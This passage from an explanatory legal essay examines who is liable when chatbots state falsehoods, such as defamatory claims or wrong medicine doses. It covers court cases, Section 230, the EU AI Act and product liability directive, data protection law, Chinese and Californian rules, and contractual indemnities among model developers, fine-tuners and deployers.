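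In Starbuck's case, Google argued that he should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem. Adams knew of no rule requiring this at such an early stage. Such a rule would be odd, because a person defamed by a chatbot cannot see its model, filters or search system. But the claimant may have to prove later that a workable fix existed.

### Immunity for other people's content

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives American website operators a defence that could end many of these cases early. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that comes from somebody else, which is why Berg could not normally sue a social network over a user's post. The protection does not cover anyone who is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

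Neither the Starbuck opinion nor the published extracts from the Walters order address Section 230, so both leave open whether it covers language models. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing about YouTube recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI that generates content does more than select or digest it and would not be protected, but his remark was not a ruling.

The answer may depend on how the chatbot came to make the claim about Berg:

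- **It quotes a forum post word for word.** The post is somebody else's content, so the argument for immunity is strong.
- **It summarises the post.** The accusation came from the forum but the wording came from the model. Courts could decide this either way.
- **It merges two pages.** One page is about Berg and another about a doctor who did lose a licence. Nobody else made the false claim, much as in Munich.
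- **It makes up the story.** There is no other author, and immunity is hard to defend.

Section 230 is therefore one of the few parts of the law under which the origin of a falsehood could decide the case. It would be hard to apply to falsehoods from pre-training. To claim immunity, a developer would have to show that the model had repeated a false claim from somebody's web page, and the methods for tracing answers to training text are not yet reliable enough for that. The developer would also have to disclose training data, which most developers keep secret.

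The defence might even favour deployers over developers. The pharmacy could argue that the false statement was information from another company, the model's supplier. That would be a reasonable argument if the pharmacy had done nothing to encourage the claim, but it would fail if the system prompt had told the chatbot to disparage local doctors.

### Suits over lost business and bad health advice

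Some pending or recent claims allege the kind of loss that was missing in Walters. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025. It alleges that an AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it over its sales practices, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. If the court treats Wolf River as a private party rather than a public figure, the company will need to prove only negligence. Cancelled contracts would also be evidence that readers took the overview as fact.

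A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says he put off seeking care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. No court has found these allegations to be true.

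In a claim like this, which does not depend on reputation, the pastor would have to show that OpenAI owed him a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused his injury. Causation will be difficult to prove, because people without a chatbot also tended to underestimate how urgent an illness was in the trial by Bean and colleagues. OpenAI could therefore argue that he might have waited anyway.

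*Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) shows how reluctant American courts have been to hold publishers liable for dangerous mistakes. Two mushroom hunters relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court applying California law held that the publisher had no duty to investigate the book's accuracy. OpenAI could cite this decision, but its position differs in two ways. Putnam had neither written nor edited the book, whereas OpenAI made the system that composed the advice. Also, every reader of a book gets the same text, while ChatGPT answers one person's description of his symptoms. The second difference seems more important, because a personal answer invites people to rely on it as they would on a doctor.

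### Who was sued, and in which role

| Case | Defendant and role | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters, Georgia, 2025 | OpenAI, developer and deployer | Won | The reader did not believe the claim, and Walters proved neither fault nor damage |
| Starbuck, Delaware, 2026 | Google, developer and deployer, and maker of the open-weight Gemma | Lost its attempt to end the case; liability undecided | Starbuck might be able to prove that people read the claims and that Google knew of them |
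| Publisher, Munich, 2026 | Google, developer and deployer | Lost most points; Google announced an appeal | The overview was Google's own statement |
| Moffatt, British Columbia, 2024 | Air Canada, deployer | Lost | The airline had not taken reasonable care over information on its own website |
| Liang, Hangzhou, reported 2026 | The company that offered the assistant | Won | The user did not prove fault or loss, and the promise did not bind the company |
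| Wolf River Electric, Minnesota, filed 2025 | Google, developer and deployer | Allegations | The company claims that readers cancelled contracts |
| Pastor, California | OpenAI, developer and deployer | Allegations | He claims that false advice delayed his treatment |

In all of these cases except Air Canada's, the company that built the model, OpenAI or Google, also offered it to the public. Air Canada had a separate supplier, but nobody sued the supplier. The courts therefore did not have to separate the two roles, and their rulings provide little evidence of how they would divide liability between separate firms.

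When the roles are split between firms, the courts' reasons would not all make the same firm liable. Under German law, the test is whose statement a sensible user would take the answer to be. A sensible user would attribute the claim about Berg to the pharmacy, whose name is on the page. But LG München I also relied on the fact that only Google could influence its AI and the algorithms behind it. The pharmacy has little such influence, while Intercom has a great deal because it trains the model and runs the search program. The maker of the base model has some.

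In the United States, the three firms would probably differ more in how far they were at fault than in whether they published the false statement. The pharmacy could be careless if it let the chatbot discuss named people, since its customers don't need that. Intercom could be careless if it had no check for accusations of crime. The maker of the base model would have the best defence, since it may not have known about Berg, the pharmacy or the product.

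Notice given to one of these firms would not automatically reach the others. A court can suppose that Google's lawyers told its engineers about a complaint, or the reverse, because they work for the same company. If Berg complains only to the pharmacy, the pharmacy can add her name to the system prompt as a forbidden subject that afternoon. But unless it also forwards the complaint to Intercom, the same model can repeat the accusation on another client's website, and Intercom can truthfully say that it did not know.

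## How regulation and contracts divide the duties

Courts decide who is liable after someone is harmed. Legislators can give each company duties in advance, and companies can pass losses to one another by contract. Few of the rules in force in December 2026 require anyone to make a chatbot's ordinary answers true. The table applies the main rules to the pharmacy chatbot that tells a parent to give a child twice the right dose of syrup.

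| Rules | Whom they bind | When they apply | Do they reach the wrong dose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers and, rarely, fine-tuners | From the model's release | No, there is no duty of accuracy |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Makers and deployers of the system | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Only if the chatbot counts as high-risk |
| EU product liability | Makers of software and its components | After an injury | Possibly |
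| EU and UK data protection | Whoever decides why and how to process personal data | In training and in use | No, only false statements about people |
| China's generative AI rules | Companies that offer the service to the public | In training and in use | Yes, as a duty to take measures |
| California's AB 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | In a lawsuit | It removes one defence |
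| US consumer protection law | Companies that sell or advertise the product | In marketing and sale | Only if the company misled or treated customers unfairly |

### What developers owe under the AI Act

The AI Act calls a company a model's "provider" if it develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which reproduces the Act's text as amended in July 2026, gives providers of general-purpose models four main duties:

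- keep technical documentation and show it to the authorities on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

None of these requires true answers. The second comes closest, since a tendency to guess the doses of rare medicines is surely a limitation. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this documentation in general terms, listing items such as the model's intended tasks, technical specifications, and the type and origin of its training data. A developer could probably supply all of that without telling Intercom how often the model gets doses wrong.

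Intercom may not be entitled even to this much. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights and architecture, is exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training Olmo 3 took about 10²⁴, by the usual estimate of six calculations per weight per token. The Allen Institute published its data anyway, but another developer of an open-weight model that size could choose to publish only the weights, the architecture, some usage information and a summary of the training content.

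Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Systemic risks include negative effects on public health, so the term might cover a popular model giving thousands of people the same dangerous advice, but it would not cover a single answer that states the wrong dose.

The four duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

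### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The Act leaves open how much a fine-tuner must change a model before it takes on a provider's duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), in a passage quoted by PYMNTS, treat a fine-tuner as a provider only if it makes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The indicative test is whether the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Even then, the fine-tuner has to document only its own changes and new training data. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

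Hardly any fine-tuner will come near the one-third threshold. The larger Olmo 3 model was trained on about 5.7 trillion tokens before post-training, so a fine-tuner would have to train it on about 1.9 trillion more to reach a third. That is 1.9 billion customer-service conversations of 1,000 tokens each. Reinforcement learning uses more computing per token, so it would need somewhat fewer tokens.

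Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that fixed thresholds apply if the fine-tuner cannot know or estimate how much computing was used to train the original model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives these as a third of 10²³ calculations for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. For a model the size of Olmo 3, the lower threshold corresponds to roughly 170 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the 1.9 trillion that applies when the original computing is known. A fine-tuner therefore benefits from finding out how its base model was trained.

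A contract can also change who the provider is. If the original developer explicitly excludes use in the EU, the company that brings the model into the EU becomes its provider. That company would then have to give the authorities documentation about training it took no part in.

A fine-tuner can make a model noticeably less truthful without taking on a model provider's duties. Betley and colleagues' fine-tuning on 6,000 examples and the Oxford researchers' training for warmth both made models less accurate, and neither would have come near the threshold of a third of the computing used to train the original model. The Commission chose that threshold to spare small companies and to single out models that have in effect become new ones. It may serve those purposes well, but it doesn't measure how fine-tuning affects accuracy.

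### Three ways to regulate those who modify models

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung examined this gap in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), four months before the guidelines appeared. They define a downstream developer as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies somebody else's model, and modifying can include building software around it. They focus mainly on weapons, cyberattacks and abusive images, but the choices they describe also apply to false answers.

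Governments could place duties directly on the companies that modify models. A company such as Intercom might have to register, test the modified model, update the developer's documentation and report incidents. The regulator could then act against the company that made the harmful change. But regulators would have many companies to oversee. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, has hosted over 900,000, many of them modified versions of others. Small companies would find compliance hardest, and some would leave the market or ignore the rules. They might also lack the access needed to find or repair a fault, particularly in a closed model.

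Governments could instead make the original developer guard against harmful modifications. The developer might have to test what fine-tuning can do to its model, vet its customers, monitor their fine-tuning, or forbid some kinds of it. This keeps the number of regulated companies small and builds on what several developers already do. But no developer can foresee every modification, and most of these controls fail once the weights are public. A cautious developer might ban useful fine-tuning or store customers' conversations for long periods to monitor them. A developer could also set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the rules forbid it to do.

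The remaining choice is to add no new regulation and instead clarify existing liability law or publish voluntary guidance. Liability law covers harms that no rule anticipated, and it costs companies little until something goes wrong. But injured people know far less than developers about how a model works, so they may be unable to prove carelessness. Voluntary guidance is cheap, but many small companies will never adopt it.

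Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance immediately, giving original developers duties that cover foreseeable modifications, and imposing duties on modifiers only if harm continues. The modifiers' duties would apply to a company that knowingly and significantly altered a regulated model's safeguards, or had other reason to believe that it had created an unacceptable risk. The company would have to register and show that the modified model was safe enough. They suggest treating heavy use of computing as one sign of such a risk, perhaps 10% of the amount that brings a model under regulation. They call that threshold very high, though it is well below the Commission's threshold of one third.

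The case for waiting is reasonable, because Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified examples of modified models causing concrete harm. They add that such harm is hard to trace to a modification, so having few examples is weak evidence of safety. Their criteria would also miss most of the fine-tuning that matters for false output, because a company that trains a chatbot to sound kind does not knowingly remove a safeguard. Their modest proposals that developers share known limitations and recommend tests fine-tuners can rerun are probably the most useful for false output. The model in which weak rules on specialists backfire is another reason not to regulate fine-tuners alone.

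### What the AI Act requires of deployers

The pharmacy's duties depend mainly on whether its chatbot is "high-risk". *Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health or safety, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. The provider must also ensure that the system is appropriately accurate and state its level of accuracy in the instructions, which is the Act's closest equivalent to a duty of truthful output.

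A pharmacy chatbot that answers questions about opening hours and products is unlikely to be high-risk. One that its maker intends for calculating a child's dose may count as a medical device, and most software of that kind would be high-risk. If the pharmacy turned a general assistant into a dose calculator, the pharmacy could become the provider. The risk category and the provider's identity therefore depend largely on the purpose a company gives its product, but a parent can ask a shopping assistant about doses even if the pharmacy didn't intend that use.

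None of the high-risk duties applies yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, they begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states. It also softened a duty on every deployer, including the pharmacy. Deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

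Some of the EU AI Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. A deployer must label AI-generated text that it publishes to inform the public about matters such as health or politics. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

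The exemption from labelling encourages checking, although a label does not itself make a statement true. The pharmacy may leave an AI-written page about flu vaccines unlabelled if someone with relevant knowledge has checked its substance, not just its spelling, or if a responsible editor controls it. The exemption does not help the parent, because a private reply about syrup is not published for the public.

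The Act does not bind people who use AI for private purposes, so a parent who posts the false dose in a family group chat is not covered. However, a lawyer who uses a chatbot at work is a deployer.

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. It also supervises systems, such as ChatGPT, whose model comes from the same corporate group. National authorities supervise most other deployers. A complaint about the pharmacy's chatbot could therefore involve both the AI Office, for the base model, and a national authority, for the product.

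### When software counts as a defective product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) is much more relevant to the parent's problem. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and it makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless. The directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or over the internet, and counts the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A chatbot released earlier can come under the directive if its maker substantially modifies it through an update.

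It is uncertain whether a false answer counts as a defect in the software. In the explanatory recitals to its new directive, the EU states that information is not a product and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The EU's highest court took the same view under the old directive in 2021, when it held that an inaccurate tip did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt.

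The better argument seems to be that the chatbot differs from a newspaper because the software produces the advice, though a developer will argue that a wrong dose is also just advice that somebody read. The parent's complaint is about a program that invents doses, and the directive expressly covers AI systems and the damage they cause when they run. The recitals also say that a service that continuously supplies traffic data to a navigation system can form part of a product. Traffic data is information, so the rules do not seem to automatically exclude information that a product needs in order to work. If so, an outdated help article might be relevant to liability as part of the chatbot, even though the pharmacy would not be liable under the directive for the same article on an ordinary web page. Courts have yet to decide this.

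The kind of loss matters as well:

- A child who falls ill from the double dose could claim, because the directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm.
- A traveller who paid too much for a flight, as Moffatt did, could not, because the directive excludes purely financial loss.
- A doctor whose reputation suffers could not claim for that alone.
- A business that lost contracts could not claim at all, because only natural persons can.

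These people would have to rely on other laws, which in Europe are mostly national. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

#### Components and later changes

If the chatbot is defective, the child can claim from more than one company. Intercom would be liable as the manufacturer of the finished software, including for any defective components it chose to build in. The maker of the base model would be liable if a defect in its model made the chatbot defective. The pharmacy could be liable if it presented itself as the manufacturer by putting its own name on the chatbot. Each liable company owes the full amount, and the companies then settle their shares among themselves.

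A fine-tuner that substantially modifies a model outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as the manufacturer of the modified model. Where product safety rules don't define a substantial modification, the term means a change to the product's performance, purpose or type that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee and that creates or increases a hazard. The definition sets no minimum amount of computation, so even a small amount of fine-tuning might qualify.

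Companies can still use the origin of a defect as a defence. The maker of a component can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the product manufacturer's instructions. A company that modified a product can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it did not affect. This second defence works well for machines, where a mechanic who replaced the brakes can point out that the steering failed. Fine-tuning may alter weights throughout a model, so a fine-tuner will struggle to identify a part it did not affect. The difficulty of tracing a falsehood to its source therefore falls on the company raising the defence.

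Claimants also get help with evidence. They must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and will presume a defect if it refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The recitals give the example of having to explain how an AI system works internally. The company can still rebut the presumption.

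Warnings help companies less than they did in Walters's case, because a warning alone does not make an otherwise defective product safe. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Companies must also allow for foreseeable carelessness and for children's behaviour. But a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so a pharmacy's chatbot does not become defective when a more accurate model comes out. The public knows that chatbots make mistakes, but no court has yet settled how often a chatbot can give a wrong dose before it counts as defective.

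A company may pay less if the injured person was also at fault, but not because a third party contributed to the harm. Here the injured person is the child, so on a literal reading, a parent who ignored the label would be a third party, and the child would still receive full compensation.

#### Free models

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company is liable for defects in the software, and the original maker is not. The Allen Institute, a non-profit, would therefore probably owe the child nothing if Olmo 3 were the base model.

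A large company that gives its model weights away is harder to classify. It may hope to sell cloud services to the people who use them, and some of its licences are too restrictive to count as open-source. Intercom should not assume that such a company will share the cost of false output.

### False statements about people

Data protection law imposes a duty of accuracy, but only for personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase false data without delay. This duty covers the claim that Dr Berg lost her licence but not the syrup dose. It falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A developer can be both the controller for training and the deployer of its own product, as OpenAI generally is with ChatGPT.

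Regulators do not require language models to be free of errors, but they have rejected the idea that a disclaimer is enough. In May 2024, a task force of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, acknowledged that ChatGPT's training was not necessarily meant to produce factual information. It held that the accuracy principle still applied because users would probably take the output as factual, and that telling them about possible errors was helpful but not sufficient.

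The UK's data protection authority said in its 2024 consultation on generative AI that how accurate a model needs to be depends on its purpose. A model that helps to write fiction can be less accurate than one that summarises complaints about real people. The authority expected developers to tell deployers how accurate a model is and which uses suit it, and it expected deployers to make sure that people do not rely on the model for uses that need more accuracy.

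Correction is the hardest part. In April 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block information about the person but not correct this one fact. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model does not store personal data as such, so people's rights concern a chatbot's inputs and outputs rather than the model's weights. On that view, Berg should complain to whoever runs the chatbot, and the maker of an open-weight model has much less responsibility after release. The European Data Protection Board took a stricter view in December 2024, concluding that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous.

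### China and the United States

China places the duties on whoever offers the service. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, bind organisations that provide text, images or other generated content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. They do not cover research or internal use that never reaches the public. Providers must take effective measures to improve the accuracy and reliability of the output and the truthfulness and accuracy of their training data. They must also handle complaints and act on illegal content.

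An earlier draft of China's generative AI rules required generated content to be true and accurate. The final version instead requires providers to take steps to improve accuracy, a duty they can meet. The rules cover ordinary false answers more directly than the AI Act does, but they do not automatically entitle a harmed user to compensation, as Liang found in Hangzhou. They also serve censorship, since they require providers to uphold "core socialist values".

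The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) takes a narrower approach. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It would bar the argument that the tribunal in British Columbia attributed to Air Canada.

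The statute neither creates a new right to compensation nor divides liability. Defendants can still argue that their conduct did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. The pharmacy could not argue that the chatbot invented the dose by itself, but it could blame Intercom's training. Intercom could reply that the pharmacy left an old article online.

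Defendants can no longer argue that "the AI did it", but they may still be able to argue that nobody could have predicted it would. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) warned that AI can behave in ways neither developers nor deployers foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply ordinary liability rules to it. The unforeseeability defence should seldom succeed when a chatbot invents facts, because this behaviour is well known in the industry.

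American federal law has no general rule on who is responsible for an AI system's false statements. The NIST profile is voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and has used this power against exaggerated claims about AI. DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 in a case the commission concluded in early 2025. The commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. A pharmacy that advertised its chatbot as "always accurate" would run a similar risk. If the pharmacy advertised the chatbot honestly but it gave a wrong dose, mostly state law would apply. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws, but it cannot repeal a state statute such as AB 316.

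### Terms, indemnities and licences

Where the law allows, companies use contracts to shift responsibility to those who use their products. In its December 2024 terms of use, OpenAI told users not to treat output as a sole source of truth, and to evaluate it, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. The terms limited OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100 or the fees the user had paid in the past twelve months. Someone who used the free version could therefore recover at most $100, where the law allowed such a limit.

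Usage policies add conditions for risky subjects. In fields such as healthcare and law, Anthropic's September 2025 policy required deployers to disclose that they used AI and to have a qualified professional review output before it reached consumers. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibited tailored medical or legal advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. A chatbot that answers dose questions within seconds can hardly meet the review requirement, so a pharmacy subject to Anthropic's policy would have had to pass those questions to a pharmacist.

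Such a policy is a sensible precaution if the developer enforces it. Otherwise it mainly helps the developer, which can cite the breach after an accident. The parent cannot normally enforce the policy, and it binds only the developer's customers. When Intercom moved Fin's conversations from Claude to Apex, Anthropic's policy stopped covering them, and any similar protection had to come from Intercom or the base model's licence.

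An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal losses. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic have all offered business customers indemnities against claims that output infringes copyright or other intellectual property. These promises have exclusions, for instance if the customer switched off safety filters or knew that the output was infringing. They do not generally cover a customer whose chatbot gave false medical advice. Under OpenAI's business terms of November 2023, customers had to indemnify OpenAI against other people's claims about the customers' own applications. Developers may prefer to cover copyright risks because they control the training data, whereas the harm from a false answer depends on thousands of products they have never seen.

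Open-weight licences usually give users no legal protection. Olmo 3 is released under the Apache 2.0 licence and DeepSeek-R1 under the MIT licence. Both licences provide the model "as is" and exclude liability as far as the law permits. Meta's licences for its Llama 3 models also required users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the model.

### Who carries the loss

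Suppose the wrong dose puts the child in hospital and causes a loss of €20,000. The pharmacy pays Intercom €2,000 a year, their contract limits Intercom's liability to one year's fees, and the base model's licence excludes all liability. These figures and terms are invented, and the table assumes the contracts are valid between the companies.

| Who compensates the child first | Pharmacy's final loss | Intercom's final loss | Base model maker's final loss |
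|---|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy | €18,000 | €2,000 | €0 |
| Intercom, with no indemnity from the pharmacy | €0 | €20,000 | €0 |
| Intercom, with a full indemnity from the pharmacy | €20,000 | €0 | €0 |

The maker of the base model pays nothing in any of these cases, even if its training made the false dose likely. The third case is the most troubling, because Intercom passes the whole loss to a shop that has far less control over the answers. The two companies in the earlier example both took care only if each bore a substantial share of the harm. Contracts like these could remove the incentive to take care, even where the law had created it.

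The child's claim does not depend on any of these terms, because a contract binds only those who agree to it and the child agreed to nothing. Under the new product liability directive, a company cannot use a contract to limit or exclude its liability to the injured person, even if that person accepted the terms. Companies remain largely free to decide among themselves who pays in the end. The directive expressly upholds one such arrangement, in which the maker of a finished product gives up its right to recover from a small company that supplied defective software.

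An indemnity is also worth only as much as the company that gave it can pay. If the pharmacy goes bankrupt after Intercom compensates the child, Intercom bears the loss despite the indemnity. If the child could sue only the pharmacy and it is bankrupt, the child bears the loss.
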